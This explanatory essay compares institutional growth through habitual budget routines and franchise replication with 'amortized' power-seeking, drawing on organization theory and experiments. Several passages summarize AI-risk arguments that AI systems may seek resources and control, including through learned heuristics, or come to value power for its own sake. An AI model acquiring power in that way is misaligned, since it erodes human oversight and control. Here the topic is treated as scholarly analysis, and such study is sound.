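# Organizational Routines and Budget-Maximizing Bureaucracies: How Institutions Gain Resources and Control Without a Plan

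## What does it mean to seek power by routine?

Firms and government agencies often gain money, staff and control by following standard procedures, without anyone planning the gain. Organization theorists call such a procedure a routine, meaning a pattern of action that familiar situations trigger and that people repeat without making a new decision each time.

Every spring, a hypothetical city parks department receives a budget form with last year's figures beside an empty column. The department's budget officer fills the column with last year's figures plus ten percent, as the previous officer did. The city council grants about half the increase each year, so after ten years a budget of 10 million dollars has grown to 16.3 million. The department now has more staff, more land and more say in where the city builds. If asked why the figure is ten percent, the officer would say that this is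 how the department makes its requests.

Now suppose that the fire department across the street also asks for ten percent more, but its chief spent a month working out what the council could afford and how large a request would provoke an audit. The two forms look identical and both departments grow, but only the fire department had a plan.

### Power as an effect

Power-seeking here means behavior that gains or protects resources, control or options that are useful for many purposes, whether or not anyone intends it. The parks department's extra money is a resource, and its say over building sites is control. A strip of land with no assigned use is an option, because the department can decide later how to use it.

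This idea of power comes from writing on the risks of artificial intelligence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. Carlsmith's worry is narrower than the definition above. It concerns systems that actively work to gain and keep power, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does nothing to resist removal. The parks department falls somewhere between the two. It gains power every year, but if the council froze every budget tomorrow, any resistance would have to come from officials thinking about what to do, not from the ten percent habit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes closer to the wide sense, with the example of an AI system that manages a company's supply chain. The system may preserve options and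 acquire resources simply because these are effective ways to run a supply chain, without necessarily wanting power as a person might.

The definition leaves out intention because outsiders can see budgets and headcounts but not motives. Requiring intention would also make it impossible to ask whether a habit can produce the same gains as a plan. As a result, the definition covers plenty of innocent behavior. A library that hires two more librarians because twice as many people visit has gained resources too. Calling its growth power-seeking doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing or specify a cause.

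Sometimes it is unclear whether power has increased. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) proves in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that no notion of power that is useful across most goals can rank every set of options an agent might face without some knowledge of the agent's ultimate goals. Similarly, if the parks department gives up a tenth of its staff in return for the freedom to move money between projects, whether it has gained or lost power depends on what it hopes to do.

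### Working it out once

The fire chief and the parks officer differ in when the thinking happened, and machine-learning researchers describe this difference with the terms "direct optimization" and "amortized strategy". Direct optimization means working out the best action for a goal at the moment of acting. A standard example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and replies afresh for each position. An amortized strategy is a learned response that somebody worked out earlier and that an agent now reuses without recomputing why it works. A neural network that has learned from millions of chess games uses one when it picks a move based on that training, without searching ahead.

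The difference is easy to write down. Let $s$ be a situation, $a$ an action, and $U(s,a)$ a measure of how well that action serves the goal in that situation. A direct optimizer computes

$$a^* = \arg\max_a U(s,a)$$

again for every new $s$. An amortized learner gathers many past situations together with answers that worked, fits a function $f$ to them, and from then on just plays $a = f(s)$. The goal, $U$, matters while the learner is finding good answers and fitting $f$. Afterwards $f$ runs without it. That is how the parks officer can fill in the form correctly, by the department's standards, with no idea what the ten percent is for.

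The name comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes a cost by spreading it over the years in which it uses the purchase. An organization can spread the work of finding a rule of thumb in the same way. Suppose that working out a budget request from scratch takes 40 hours of staff time. Finding a good rule takes 600 hours of trying different requests and watching what the council accepts, but applying it then takes only 1 hour. After $n$ requests, the staff have spent $600 + n$ hours in total, or $600/n + 1$ per request. The first request takes 601 hours, but by the sixteenth the average has dropped to 38.5, just below the 40 hours needed to start from scratch. If a city's 20 departments share the rule and each makes one request a year, they reach that point within the first year. Over fifteen years they make 300 requests in 900 hours, an average of 3 hours each, instead of 12,000 hours.

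The city gives up the ability to respond when things change. Suppose the council announces that it will audit any department that asks for more than three percent. The fire chief recalculates and asks for three. If asking for ten really is a habit, the parks officer still asks for ten and gets audited. Given enough time to compute, a direct optimizer like the fire chief can depart from its past behavior by any amount. An amortized strategy like the parks officer's can only apply old lessons to new situations, and is likely to do worse the less those situations resemble the old ones.

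Few real agents rely only on routine or only on planning. The Go-playing program AlphaGo used learned judgments to pick out promising moves and then searched among them. People act out of habit in familiar surroundings and plan when something new comes up. Budgeting can also mix the two. An official may accept last year's allocation without question as the base for this year's budget, then think hard about how much to add.

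### Why a habit can look like a strategy

One argument for expecting habits to gain power starts from a claim about agents that reason. The instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that certain intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Staying in existence is one such aim, and writers on the subject usually add acquiring resources and keeping options open. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the step from "power would help" to "agents will pursue it."

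More than forty years earlier, the economist William Niskanen (1968) made a similar argument about government in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*. He listed things that the head of an agency might want, including salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage and ease of making changes, and argued that all of them rise with the agency's total budget. If so, an official who cares more about reform than pay has the same reason to want a larger budget as one who wants a nicer office.

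Bostrom's version depends on reasoning, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize that resources would help. But a habit of seeking resources can spread because resources help, even if nobody recognizes that they do. Suppose that the city's departments once asked for money in different ways, some for less than the year before and some for more. Those that asked for more usually got more, and their projects went better. The people who had drawn up those requests did it the same way next time and then taught their successors to do the same. Parks, police and libraries have very different purposes, but money helps with each of them, so the same habit could take hold in all three without anyone having to think that money is useful for many ends.

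Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make this argument about AI. They mostly expect very capable systems to plan, but they add that a system that cannot plan, and runs entirely on rules of thumb from its training, might still seek power to a dangerous degree, because training selects those rules for their usefulness. The argument shows that this could happen but not how often it does. It also depends on what the training rewarded. A council that punished every request for a budget increase would have taught its departments not to ask, however useful the money might have been.

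*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2022 theorem on power-seeking by Turner and Tadepalli that applies to more than perfect reasoners. It covers a broad class of decision-makers that can be re-aimed at different goals by changing a parameter. For many possible goals, such decision-makers tend to move toward states that keep more options open, though the theorem doesn't settle what any particular agent will do. The parks officer's rule can't be re-aimed, since it yields ten percent whatever the department is for. The process that produced the rule seems closer to re-aimable, because the same trial and error could have served any mission the council was willing to fund, but this is only a loose analogy with the theorem.

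A habit of gaining power can also become a desire for it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that an AI system might come to value power for its own sake if gaining power repeatedly goes along with success at a task. Something similar could happen to the parks officer, who began by copying a form. After some years of growth, the officer could come to enjoy running a large department and start planning how to defend the ten percent.

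### Bureaus, sponsors and foresight

The parks department is what Niskanen called a bureau. His 1971 definition, quoted in *Bureaucracy and Public Economics*, covers nonprofit organizations that are funded mainly by an appropriation or grant from a sponsor, and in which no individual may legally keep the difference between revenue and cost. The sponsor is the body that grants the money, such as a legislature, a ministry or, here, the city council. The council pays one sum for the whole park maintenance program, whereas a shop's customers pay for each item. Niskanen's example of a pure bureau was the US Department of Defense. He considered the Post Office and most colleges and hospitals mixtures, since they sold part of their output at a price per unit. He began by assuming that sponsors are passive, as The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) recounts, so in his account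 only the bureau makes choices. A real council may make choices too, or it may have habits of its own, like granting half of whatever departments ask for.

Theories of institutional growth differ a good deal in how much foresight they assume, and they run roughly from none to a lot:

| Theory | What produces the growth | What somebody has to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Organizations with growth-producing routines expand while others shrink or die | Nothing |
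| Routines and rules of thumb | People repeat what they did last time | Very little, beyond recognizing a familiar situation |
| Replication | A firm sets up a working copy of a routine at a new site | That the copy will probably work, though not why |
| Unused managerial services | Managers look for something to do with spare capacity | Which kinds of expansion would pay |
| Managerial empire-building | Managers enlarge the firm for their own benefit | What a larger firm would bring them |
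| Budget maximization | Heads of bureaus seek the largest budget the sponsor will grant | How the sponsor will respond |

The fourth row, from the economist Edith Penrose, is the hardest to place. Unused managerial services are work that a firm's managers could do but that the firm does not need at its present size. This spare capacity can appear without anyone planning it, but someone has to decide how to use it, and in Penrose's account managers do so deliberately.

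Niskanen's officials also make choices. In his 1968 article, he predicts that they will spend a significant part of their time promoting demand for what their bureau produces, and that a bureau with money to spare will not cooperate with an analyst who looks for savings. It is hard to see how anyone could do much of this purely by habit. Niskanen's claim therefore goes further than "officials maximize their budgets" as a summary of results, which an economist could accept even if no official ever calculated anything.

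Calling institutional growth "amortized power-seeking" is therefore an interpretation, not a finding of economics, and the evidence may or may not support it. The phrase applies a term from machine learning to a body of work on other questions, and both Penrose and Niskanen describe people who are aware of what they are doing.

Actual city budgets give a further reason for caution. Friedman's *Municipal Policy Making*, a 1973 doctoral dissertation, drew on interviews with 169 officials in fourteen middle-sized Michigan cities. Department heads asked for more than they had received the year before. The city's executive cut the requests but still recommended an increase, and the legislature cut further but still approved one. On the surface, this matches the parks department example. Yet Friedman found that incrementalism, the theory that budgets move in small steps from last year's figure,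 did little to explain the amounts. Executives suspected departments of padding their requests. Friedman concluded that department heads asked for more because they were advocates of their programs, and that they held back items they expected to lose, which takes some foresight.

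## How do organizations store past decisions in routines?

When the parks officer writes down ten percent, they are reusing a decision someone else made years ago. The idea that organizations do much of their work this way goes back to Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist. From the 1940s on, Simon argued that people in organizations have too little time, information and attention to compare every option. Instead they "satisfice", which means they decide what result would be acceptable, look at options one at a time, and take the first that meets that standard. For example, a manager who needs a mower for under 9,000 dollars buys the first adequate one.

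Satisficing explains when a search stops, and Richard Cyert and James March also explained what starts one in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). A firm that meets its targets keeps following its standard operating procedures, the rules its staff use to set prices, place orders or hire. When results fall short, people look for a fix, usually near the problem and similar to what they already do. Cyert and March thought many of these rules change so slowly that a model of a firm can treat them as nearly constant.

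Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter based a general theory on routines in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They used "routine" to mean any regular and predictable pattern in a firm's behavior, from production techniques to hiring and firing procedures. They compared routines to genes because firms carry them from year to year and competition favors some over others.

The comparison became so popular that people began to call anything stable a routine. Cohen, Burkhart and colleagues (1996), in *Routines and Other Recurring Action Patterns of Organizations*, report on a workshop where Winter and six other researchers tried to clarify the definition. They discussed defining a routine as a capability that an organization has learned under selective pressure and can carry out repeatedly in some context. They could not agree on whether the definition should include deliberate choices.

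Winter answered by dividing routines in the wide sense into two kinds. Routines in the narrow sense are complex, largely unconscious skills, such as a bank teller's handling of a transaction. Rules of thumb are simple numerical rules that people apply knowingly, such as spending a fixed share of sales on research. The parks officer's ten percent is a rule of thumb.

Winter put government bureaucracies' budget allocations in a different category. These can follow a simple formula based on past shares even if nobody involved acknowledges using one. A steady pattern in a city's budgets is therefore not enough to establish that a routine exists.

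### How a solution becomes a default

Suppose the parks department discovers that it has paid twice for the same mowers. The bookkeeper suggests that the storekeeper sign a slip for each delivery before anyone pays the bill. The double payments stop, and nobody looks for a better method because this one is good enough.

With repetition, the solution then takes less thought. At first the storekeeper has to ask what to write on the slip, and the bookkeeper has to remember to wait for it. After fifty deliveries, neither has to think about it. By then the solution is also divided into skills held by different people. The storekeeper can check a crate against an order, and the bookkeeper can turn a signed slip into a payment, but neither could easily do the other's job. The skills fit together because each person's action is the next person's cue. The storekeeper counts and signs when a truck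 arrives, the bookkeeper pays when the slip arrives, and a clerk closes the order when the payment record arrives.

Later both original employees retire, and the city buys accounting software that rejects duplicate bills. The slip no longer prevents anything, but the new storekeeper still signs it, because a delivery there isn't finished until somebody has signed. The slip has also given the storeroom some control that nobody at the department planned. Suppliers try to stay on good terms with the storekeeper because a slow signature delays their payment.

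Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe how organizations draw inferences from their history and encode them in routines. People who never lived through that history can then use the lessons without knowing where they came from, so routines can survive considerable staff turnover. This is close to the definition of an amortized strategy, since somebody put in the effort to learn the lesson once and others go on using it.

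An organization can keep a lesson without any one person knowing all of it. Cohen and colleagues list several places where it can be stored, including individual memories, shared terms, tools and floor plans, archives, and stories that people retell. They note that replacing a tool with a supposedly equivalent one can change a routine, because the old tool was part of the memory. If the parks department moved from paper slips to email, the bookkeeper might lose the cue to pay.

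Nelson and Winter also described a routine as a truce. Perhaps the storekeeper and the bookkeeper once fought over who would take the blame for missing mowers, and the slip settled it. Both sides might then leave the procedure alone to avoid another fight. In a comment that Cohen and colleagues include, Benjamin Coriat and Giovanni Dosi give a larger example, the factory routines associated with Taylorism, a management system that divided work into small, closely specified tasks. These routines changed who held knowledge and power in the factory, and open social conflict accompanied their spread. A procedure that people now follow out of habit may have begun as a deliberate bid for control, so the habit is poor evidence of how the control arose.

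### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

The previous section suggested that a habit of asking for money could spread because departments that asked for more usually got more. This explanation assumes people can tell which of their actions brought in the money. Levitt and March call it "superstitious learning" when people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about how their actions and the results are connected.

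Suppose that a property boom raises a city's revenue, and the council increases every department's budget by five percent regardless of what each requested. The parks department had asked for ten percent, submitted its form early and attached photographs. Because its budget grew, all three practices appear to have worked. Levitt and March point out that only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure in very good times, and that no routine succeeds in very bad times. A department can therefore develop a firm habit of asking for ten percent during a boom, even though doing so never gained it anything.

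Moving targets make the problem worse. Organizations commonly judge success against a target that follows their own past results. One simple version is

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + \lambda (R_t - T_t),$$

where $T_t$ is this year's target, $R_t$ is this year's result, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the speed at which the target adapts. If $\lambda$ is close to 1, next year's target is nearly this year's result, and whether the organization beats it is close to chance. If $\lambda$ is close to 0, the organization can count as a success or a failure for many years in a row, almost regardless of what it does. In neither case do its people learn much about which routines work.

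Even accurate feedback can mislead an organization when it compares a familiar procedure with a new one, because people get better with practice and have practiced only the familiar one. Levitt and March call the result a competency trap, in which an organization does well enough with an inferior procedure that it never gets enough experience with a superior one to make it worth using.

Research on aircraft production in the 1930s and 1940s supplied a formula for the effect of practice. If $C_1$ is the direct labor cost of the first airframe, the cost of the $n$th is roughly

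$$C_n = C_1 n^{-a},$$

where $a$ is a constant. With $a$ at about 0.32, each doubling of experience cuts the cost by a fifth.

Suppose the parks department draws up a maintenance plan every month. The first plan took 100 hours of staff time, and the sixteenth took 41. A consultant then offers a better method. The first plan made with it would take 80 hours, and the time would fall at the same rate as before. With equal practice, the new method always takes a fifth less time.

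| Month after the offer | Hours with the new method | Hours if the staff keep the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 64 | 39 |
| 4 | 51 | 38 |
| 8 | 41 | 36 |
| 16 | 33 | 33 |
| 32 | 26 | 29 |

Staff who try the new method for two months will probably conclude that it is worse. It matches the old method only in the sixteenth month, and the department needs more than five years to recover the extra hours it spent on learning, so a manager who expects to leave in two years has a sensible reason to refuse.

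Levitt and March add that an inferior procedure is unlikely to last if the alternative is much better. Organizations are less likely to get trapped in an inferior procedure if they quickly become skilled at the new one, but more likely if they quickly settle on which procedure they prefer, because they then drop the new one too early. The same mechanism could favor budget growth. A department that has spent twenty years asking for money and has never practiced cutting costs will find that asking works better, even if cutting would have worked just as well with equal practice.

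### Routines in a card game

It is hard to watch a routine form in a real organization because most routines are already old when a researcher arrives. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, produced routines in a laboratory with a two-player card game called Target the Two.

The game uses six cards: the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card, two lie face up and two face down. One of the face-up cards is in the "target" position, and the two players work together to get the two of hearts there. On each turn a player exchanges the card in hand for one on the table, or passes. One player, the Color-Keeper, may exchange with the target only if both cards are the same color, and the other, the Number-Keeper, only if both have the same number. The players can't see each other's cards or talk. They earn a dollar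 for each hand they complete, less ten cents for each move, so they earn more by being both quick and careful.

There are two main ways to win. Say the four of clubs is in the target. The Color-Keeper can replace it with the two of clubs, which the Number-Keeper then replaces with the two of hearts. Or the Number-Keeper can play the four of hearts first, and the Color-Keeper finishes with the two of hearts. Which way is shorter depends on where the cards are. Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2022) explain in *Target-the-Two* that certain cards come to trigger each partner's part. Once a pair has settled on the first method, a Number-Keeper who sees the two of clubs in the target knows to bring the two of hearts. The card prompts the next step, as the delivery slip does in the parks department.

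Pairs played two rounds of forty hands. In the second round, the winning card changed to the two of clubs and the players swapped roles, so repeating the moves that had solved an earlier deal no longer worked. Cohen and Bacdayan looked for repeated sequences of actions, which they considered the clearest mark of routine behavior. They found that pairs developed interlocking patterns with the main characteristics of organizational routines. Players became reasonably competent after about ten hands, or roughly thirty moves each, and the sequences of actions they performed as a unit grew longer with experience.

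Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that each player had stored one part of the routine in procedural memory, the kind that lets people ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. Such memories fade slowly, are hard to put into words and transfer poorly to new tasks. That would help explain why routines are fast and reliable, and why people sometimes apply them automatically where they don't fit.

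The experiment is good evidence that two people can build a routine quickly without a written rule or a conversation. It doesn't test whether routines gain power, because the partners want the same thing and neither can profit at the other's expense. Coriat and Dosi raised a similar objection at the time and asked for a version in which players compete over how to divide the gains.

Later experiments with the game tested how firmly players keep to what they learn. *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (Egidi 1995), which reports a replication, found that players explore only a small part of the possible rules and memorize a simple personal set. Egidi and Alessandro Narduzzo (1997) then trained one group of pairs on deals that suited one method and another group on deals that suited the other. When both groups later received identical deals, they still played differently.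 Some pairs used the method from their training on every remaining hand, even where the other was shorter. Economists call this path dependence: behavior depends on the order of past experiences as well as on the present situation.

This can happen without a partner. Attanasi and colleagues had 480 people at a music festival in southern Italy play both roles. The first sixteen hands all suited one method, while about half of the next sixteen suited the other. Only a minority of the players who got that far stuck with their original method in at least three-quarters of the later hands (19 percent of those trained on one method and 35 percent of those trained on the other). Sticking with one method improved results for people who had not mastered the game, because they played faster and more consistently.

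### When the rules suddenly change

In *When Reflection Hurts*, Alves, Vastola and colleagues (2023) tested whether people need to stop and think when a routine no longer fits. Eighty pairs of MBA students with experience leading groups played a round of a card game. Before the second round, half the pairs wrote about a time when intuition had served them well or reflection badly, and the other half wrote about a time when reflection had served them well or intuition badly. The experimenters then changed the winning card and swapped the players' roles. Half the pairs in each condition could also see how far they were from the shortest solution.

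Pairs nudged toward intuition earned an average of $28.35 in the second round, compared with $26.82 for pairs nudged toward reflection. Most of the gap came from pairs without the extra information, among which the intuitive pairs averaged $28.11 and the reflective pairs $25.68. Among pairs with the information, the averages were $28.60 and $27.96, a difference the researchers considered inconclusive.

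This complicates the contrast between the fire chief, who recalculates, and the parks officer, who gets audited. Thinking without rehearsing old moves is different from sticking to an old routine, and the intuitive pairs could learn a new routine from fast feedback over forty hands, while a parks officer gets feedback once a year. Both groups also earned more in the second round than in the first, when each averaged about 23.50, so much of their skill must have survived the change. Every pair wrote one kind of essay or the other, so we can't tell from this comparison whether intuition helped or reflection hurt.

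Wollersheim and Heimeriks found evidence pointing the other way in *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*. In their extended version of the game, with 168 participants, the groups that adapted better played more deliberately. But the researchers had sorted pairs by how well the pairs coped with the change, so good players may simply have been more deliberate. Alves and colleagues assigned the two styles at random, so their study is better evidence on cause, though a short writing task is a weak stand-in for how a manager usually thinks.

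### Routines that change as people perform them

In all of these experiments the shock came from outside, but routines can also change without one. For *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (2000), Martha Feldman spent about 1,750 hours over four years in the student housing department of a large state university. She followed five yearly routines: budgeting, hiring, training staff, opening the residence halls, and closing them. Most of them changed substantially, although she had picked them because she thought they would be the least likely to change.

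Hiring is the clearest case. At first, applicants applied to each hall where they wanted to work, went through a separate screening at each, and could receive several offers or rejections. By the end, they sent one application, went through one central screening, interviewed at the halls that interested them and received a single offer. The sequence of applying, screening, interviewing and offering stayed the same. In Feldman's account, people revise a routine when its results fall short of their ideals or open up new possibilities.

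Feldman and Brian Pentland generalized the point in 2003 by distinguishing the "ostensive" part of a routine, the general idea of how it goes, from the "performative" part, what particular people do at particular times and places. Each performance can change the general idea, which then guides later performances. Labor unions rely on the gap between the two parts when they "work to rule", since staff who follow written procedures exactly can bring an organization to a halt.

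Koumakhov and Daoud (2017), in *Routine and reflexivity*, object that this definition conflates a rule with the behavior that follows it. They also defend Simon, whom Feldman and Pentland had grouped with theorists who leave people no room to think. On their reading, Simon's rules are mental structures that people interpret with some flexibility. Both sides accept that people think when they follow routines, and they disagree mainly about where in a routine that thinking occurs.

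Researchers have often likened routines to computer programs, although Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) note that some of the same researchers also saw routines adapt. A program, like the fixed function $f$ that an amortized learner applies, stays the same between uses unless somebody rewrites it. Feldman's routines are closer to a learner that never stops training, because the people in them can notice a result, dislike it and try something else. Her hiring example also involved control, since the new procedure moved applicant screening from the separate halls to a central process. Anyone who saw only the finished routine, running smoothly every spring, could easily mistake that shift in control for habit.

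## How do firms and franchises grow by copying routines?

The student housing staff that Feldman observed worked on one campus and could change a routine by doing it differently the next spring. A chain of shops has a harder job because its managers need strangers in hundreds of towns to keep doing the same things in the same way. When they succeed, the chain gains revenue, staff and territory from a procedure that somebody worked out once.

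Economists call the copying of routines replication, and the working example that people copy is the template. *Four Rs of Profitability* (Winter, 1995) explains why a firm would want to copy a profitable routine and why copying it has costs.

### Why copying beats starting over

Business strategists call anything that makes a firm stronger a "resource", such as a patent or a rich ore deposit. Winter argued that a routine is a resource too. A sandwich shop that serves 200 people an hour, for example, has ovens, eight workers, and a way of dividing the work among them. If a second shop with different ovens and workers can use nearly the same division of work, then the pattern has value of its own. A competitor can buy the ovens and pay the same wages, but it can't hire eight people who already know how to work together in that way.

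The owner could instead let the second shop's staff work out their own method. Winter thought this was almost always the worse choice. The firm has already gone through trial and error, and a second round might produce a different method, as it did for the card players who trained on different deals. The new method's costs and quality would be unknown, and the first shop's profits wouldn't help predict either. It might also clash with how the firm orders bread or trains managers.

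Speed also matters because high profits attract imitators. Winter's advice was "when successful, copy yourself before others copy you." The owner has an advantage because new staff can watch the work from behind the original counter, while a rival has to guess how it is done from the customers' side.

### What it costs to teach a second site

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that information is expensive to create and very cheap to reproduce. A sandwich recipe might take a year to develop and a minute to photocopy. The hundredth hour of ordinary labor, by contrast, costs as much as the first. Winter placed the skills of a trained team between the two. The first team is the most expensive, but later teams still need teaching because much of the knowledge is tacit, or hard to put into words.

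The people best able to teach a routine are usually those the firm can least spare. In Winter's example of a second production line, the engineers who could design it well are those who have spent years fixing faults on the first one, and they are still busy doing so. Newly hired engineers lack their knowledge.

A small model makes the trade-off visible. Let $K_t$ be the number of skilled workers in year $t$, $s$ the share of their time that goes to teaching, and $k$ the number of new skilled workers that one full-time teacher produces in a year. If $Y_t$ is output, measured in years of skilled work, then

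$$K_{t+1} = (1 + sk)K_t, \qquad Y_t = (1 - s)K_t.$$

A firm that starts with 100 skilled workers and never teaches anyone produces 100 units every year. If it instead spends a tenth of its workers' time on teaching, and each full year of teaching time produces two new workers, it makes 90 units in the first year, 108 in the second and about 130 in the third. Its total output is slightly behind after two years and well ahead after three. Even if everybody taught full time, leaving the firm with nothing to sell, the workforce could only triple each year.

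Opening a restaurant takes a lot of managers' time. *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning*, a recent study of a franchise chain, repeats a 1990s account of a district manager at the hamburger chain Hardee's. She estimated that a single opening took more than half her working time for several weeks, while she was still responsible for several existing restaurants. Penrose made the limit on managers' time central to her theory of growth in 1959, and Winter extended the point to skilled staff in general.

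Accountants record spending on teaching routines as a current expense, although much of it is an investment, so a fast-growing chain looks less profitable than it is. Once growth slows, its return on assets looks too high because the skills were never counted as assets.

### Finding out what to copy

In *Replication as Strategy*, Winter and Szulanski (2001) described replication as having two phases. The firm first creates and refines its business model (exploration), then holds the model steady and copies it on a large scale (exploitation). They found companies using replication in more than 60 industries and disagreed with the common view that chains simply repeat an easy formula.

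Firms explore to find what Winter and Szulanski called the "Arrow core", after Arrow's work on information. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss, 2009) describes it as essentially the full and correct specification of what can be copied in a business model and of where the model would work best. No one knows all this in advance. The founder of a successful café can't tell whether customers come for the short menu, the corner site or the barista who remembers their names. Opening a few more cafés would answer part of that question. The founder would then standardize whatever seemed to work, along with many features that nobody had tested.

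This is why Winter and Szulanski preferred copying a working outlet to following head office's description of one. Bengtsson and Lindkvist explain in *Replication* that a good outlet probably contains parts of the Arrow core that nobody has noticed, so staff have to pick them up by working alongside people who already do the job. In *Replicating Organizational Knowledge*, Baden-Fuller and Winter (2005) contrast teaching by template, where the teacher tells the learner to copy exactly, "but don't ask me why," with teaching by principles, where the teacher explains why a method works and lets the learner try to achieve the same result.

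Exact copies also make faults easier to find. If a new café copies everything and still loses money, its manager can compare it with the original piece by piece. If the manager has already changed the menu, opening hours and supplier, the comparison is much less useful, and the changes may interfere with one another. But exact copying also means that the new site has to ignore improvements, possibly for years. Winter and Szulanski called this tension the replication dilemma.

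Some firms copy a routine and improve it at the same time. For *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled* (2014), D'Adderio spent three years following an electronics company as it moved production of a computer server between sites. Its staff kept up two sets of practices, one for matching the original and one for improving on it, and shifted the balance between them over time. Foss and Anna Jonsson found that IKEA also went on experimenting with its model while copying it. The two phases are therefore better read as one strategy among several than as stages that every growing chain passes through.

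### Mail Boxes Etc. in 23 countries

Mail Boxes Etc., an American franchise chain, expanded abroad by selling master licenses. A master licensee bought the right to build a network of franchised shops in a country and received a 52-week plan with 335 steps for building it. In *Growing through copying*, Szulanski and Jensen (2008) measured how closely licensees in 23 countries followed the plan and compared this with how their networks grew.

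*When innovation hurts*, an account from BYU, where Jensen taught, describes two of the company's licensees. The Austrian licensee thought his market was too different from the United States for the plan to work unchanged, so he looked for better-educated franchisees who could innovate in their own shops. They expected a higher return on their money than the shops provided, and the supply of willing franchisees shrank. The Canadian licensee had the same doubts but copied the plan exactly for four years, and started to adapt it only when he felt he understood why it worked. Canada became the company's second-largest network.

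Across all the countries, licensees who followed 33 more steps, about a tenth of the plan, had 20 more stores after eight years. The average licensee followed about half the steps, and BYU puts the gain from following all of them at 163 stores over the same period. At 20 stores per tenth of the plan, following the other half would add only about 100, so the larger figure is probably best treated as a rough projection. After eight years, the advantage faded and local adaptation became more important.

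Licensees also chose how much to copy. A licensee in a country that resembled the United States would have found more of the steps usable, and might have had an easier market anyway. But *Growing through copying* reports that the benefit of exact copying in a network's first year lasted for several years. Early copying therefore came before at least some of the growth, which is some evidence that it helped.

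### Do accurate copies survive?

Most franchisees run a single shop, although a master licensee builds a network. In *Reproducing Knowledge*, Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2012) used records of one large franchise organization's units over time to test whether departing from the template affected survival. They used product lines as a proxy for whether a unit followed the required routines. The later *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning* reports that units that departed from the routines were substantially more likely to fail.

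That later study covers all 2,444 outlets that an unnamed US chain opened between 1991 and 2000, with 144,631 monthly observations. The chain required each outlet to offer thirteen products and services, including mailbox rental, photocopying and shipping, and the researchers counted how many were missing each month. On average, an outlet lacked about one. Outlets that lacked at least one had sales 5.53 percent lower on average.

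The researchers acknowledge that this measure is coarse, because an outlet can offer photocopying and still do it badly. Causation could also run partly in the other direction, if owners with weak sales drop services that few customers want.

The study's main question was whether opening new outlets harms existing ones. The chain had divided the country among 72 area operators, who both recruited new franchisees and checked on existing shops. When an operator opened outlets faster, adherence at existing ones fell by a statistically clear but very small amount. The study's coefficients imply about 0.005 more missing products per outlet for each additional opening in a month. In an average-sized area of 41 outlets, five extra openings would mean roughly one more missing product in total. The effect was weaker where operators had already seen poorly adhering outlets close, and where they were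 used to an uneven pace of openings.

Not all adaptation is a mistake. In a dissertation on replication, Jensen (2006) found that moderate adaptation was associated with better performance, but that any adaptation early or late in a unit's life was harmful. The harm from early adaptation matches the Canadian licensee's experience. The harm from late adaptation seems to conflict with the finding that national networks benefit from local adaptation after eight years, although a shop and a network of shops may age differently. In *Getting It Right the Second Time*, Szulanski and Winter (2002) advised managers to copy exactly and modify the copy only once it is running. They also warned that nearly all attempts at replication fail.

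The same few researchers proposed much of this theory and ran many of the tests, mostly on franchises. Their results are good evidence for copying first in a business like mailbox rental, but weaker evidence for doing so in hospitals or software firms, where an unchanged template would go out of date much sooner.

### Banc One

Banc One, an Ohio bank holding company, grew by buying other banks and making them more like itself. Starting in the mid-1980s, it bought banks from Wisconsin to Texas. By 1992 it was the ninth-largest bank in the United States and had raised its earnings per share for 24 years in a row (Liedtka 1994, *Banc One Corporation (Abridged)*). *Banc One's Halcyon Days of Merger Integration* (Darden School of Business) describes a bank that treated acquisitions as an ongoing line of business.

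Banc One's managers wanted a company "just like Banc One, but larger," according to American Banker's *Workshop helps Banc One put its stamp on acquisitions*. An acquired bank kept its chief executive and board, but its senior managers soon went to "Banc One College", a two-week workshop that ran eighteen hours a day, with speeches, small group meetings, aerobics at dawn and outdoor excursions. Szulanski also studied how the bank replicated its practices, and Bengtsson and Lindkvist note that it did so in large part through central staff and explicit routines. The bank relied less on a single branch for others to imitate than the 2001 theory recommends.

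The bank copied its routines unevenly. It began a drive to standardize in the 1990s, and an analyst quoted in American Banker's *On the Move to Pull Banc One Together* said the bank expected standardization, consolidation and further acquisitions to add at least $1.2 billion to pretax earnings by 1999. Yet some years later, when Jamie Dimon was chairman, American Banker's *Pulling Things Together* reported that the bank still had no standard operating practices across its markets. It ran seven different deposit systems, and Dimon complained that the lack of uniformity hurt customer service and raised costs. The bank decided to base its new system on the most widely used of the seven, so it chose a template long after most of its growth.

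Banc One evidently bought banks and trained their managers without making the banks' operations alike. Some of its growth came from the purchases, so a firm's size is poor evidence that it has copied its routines accurately.

### How much of this is planned?

Firms that grow by replication do so deliberately. Master licensees paid for the right to build a network. Banc One's managers could describe the company they were aiming for. The area operators in the US chain received a share of every new franchisee's initial fee, which gave them a reason to keep opening shops.

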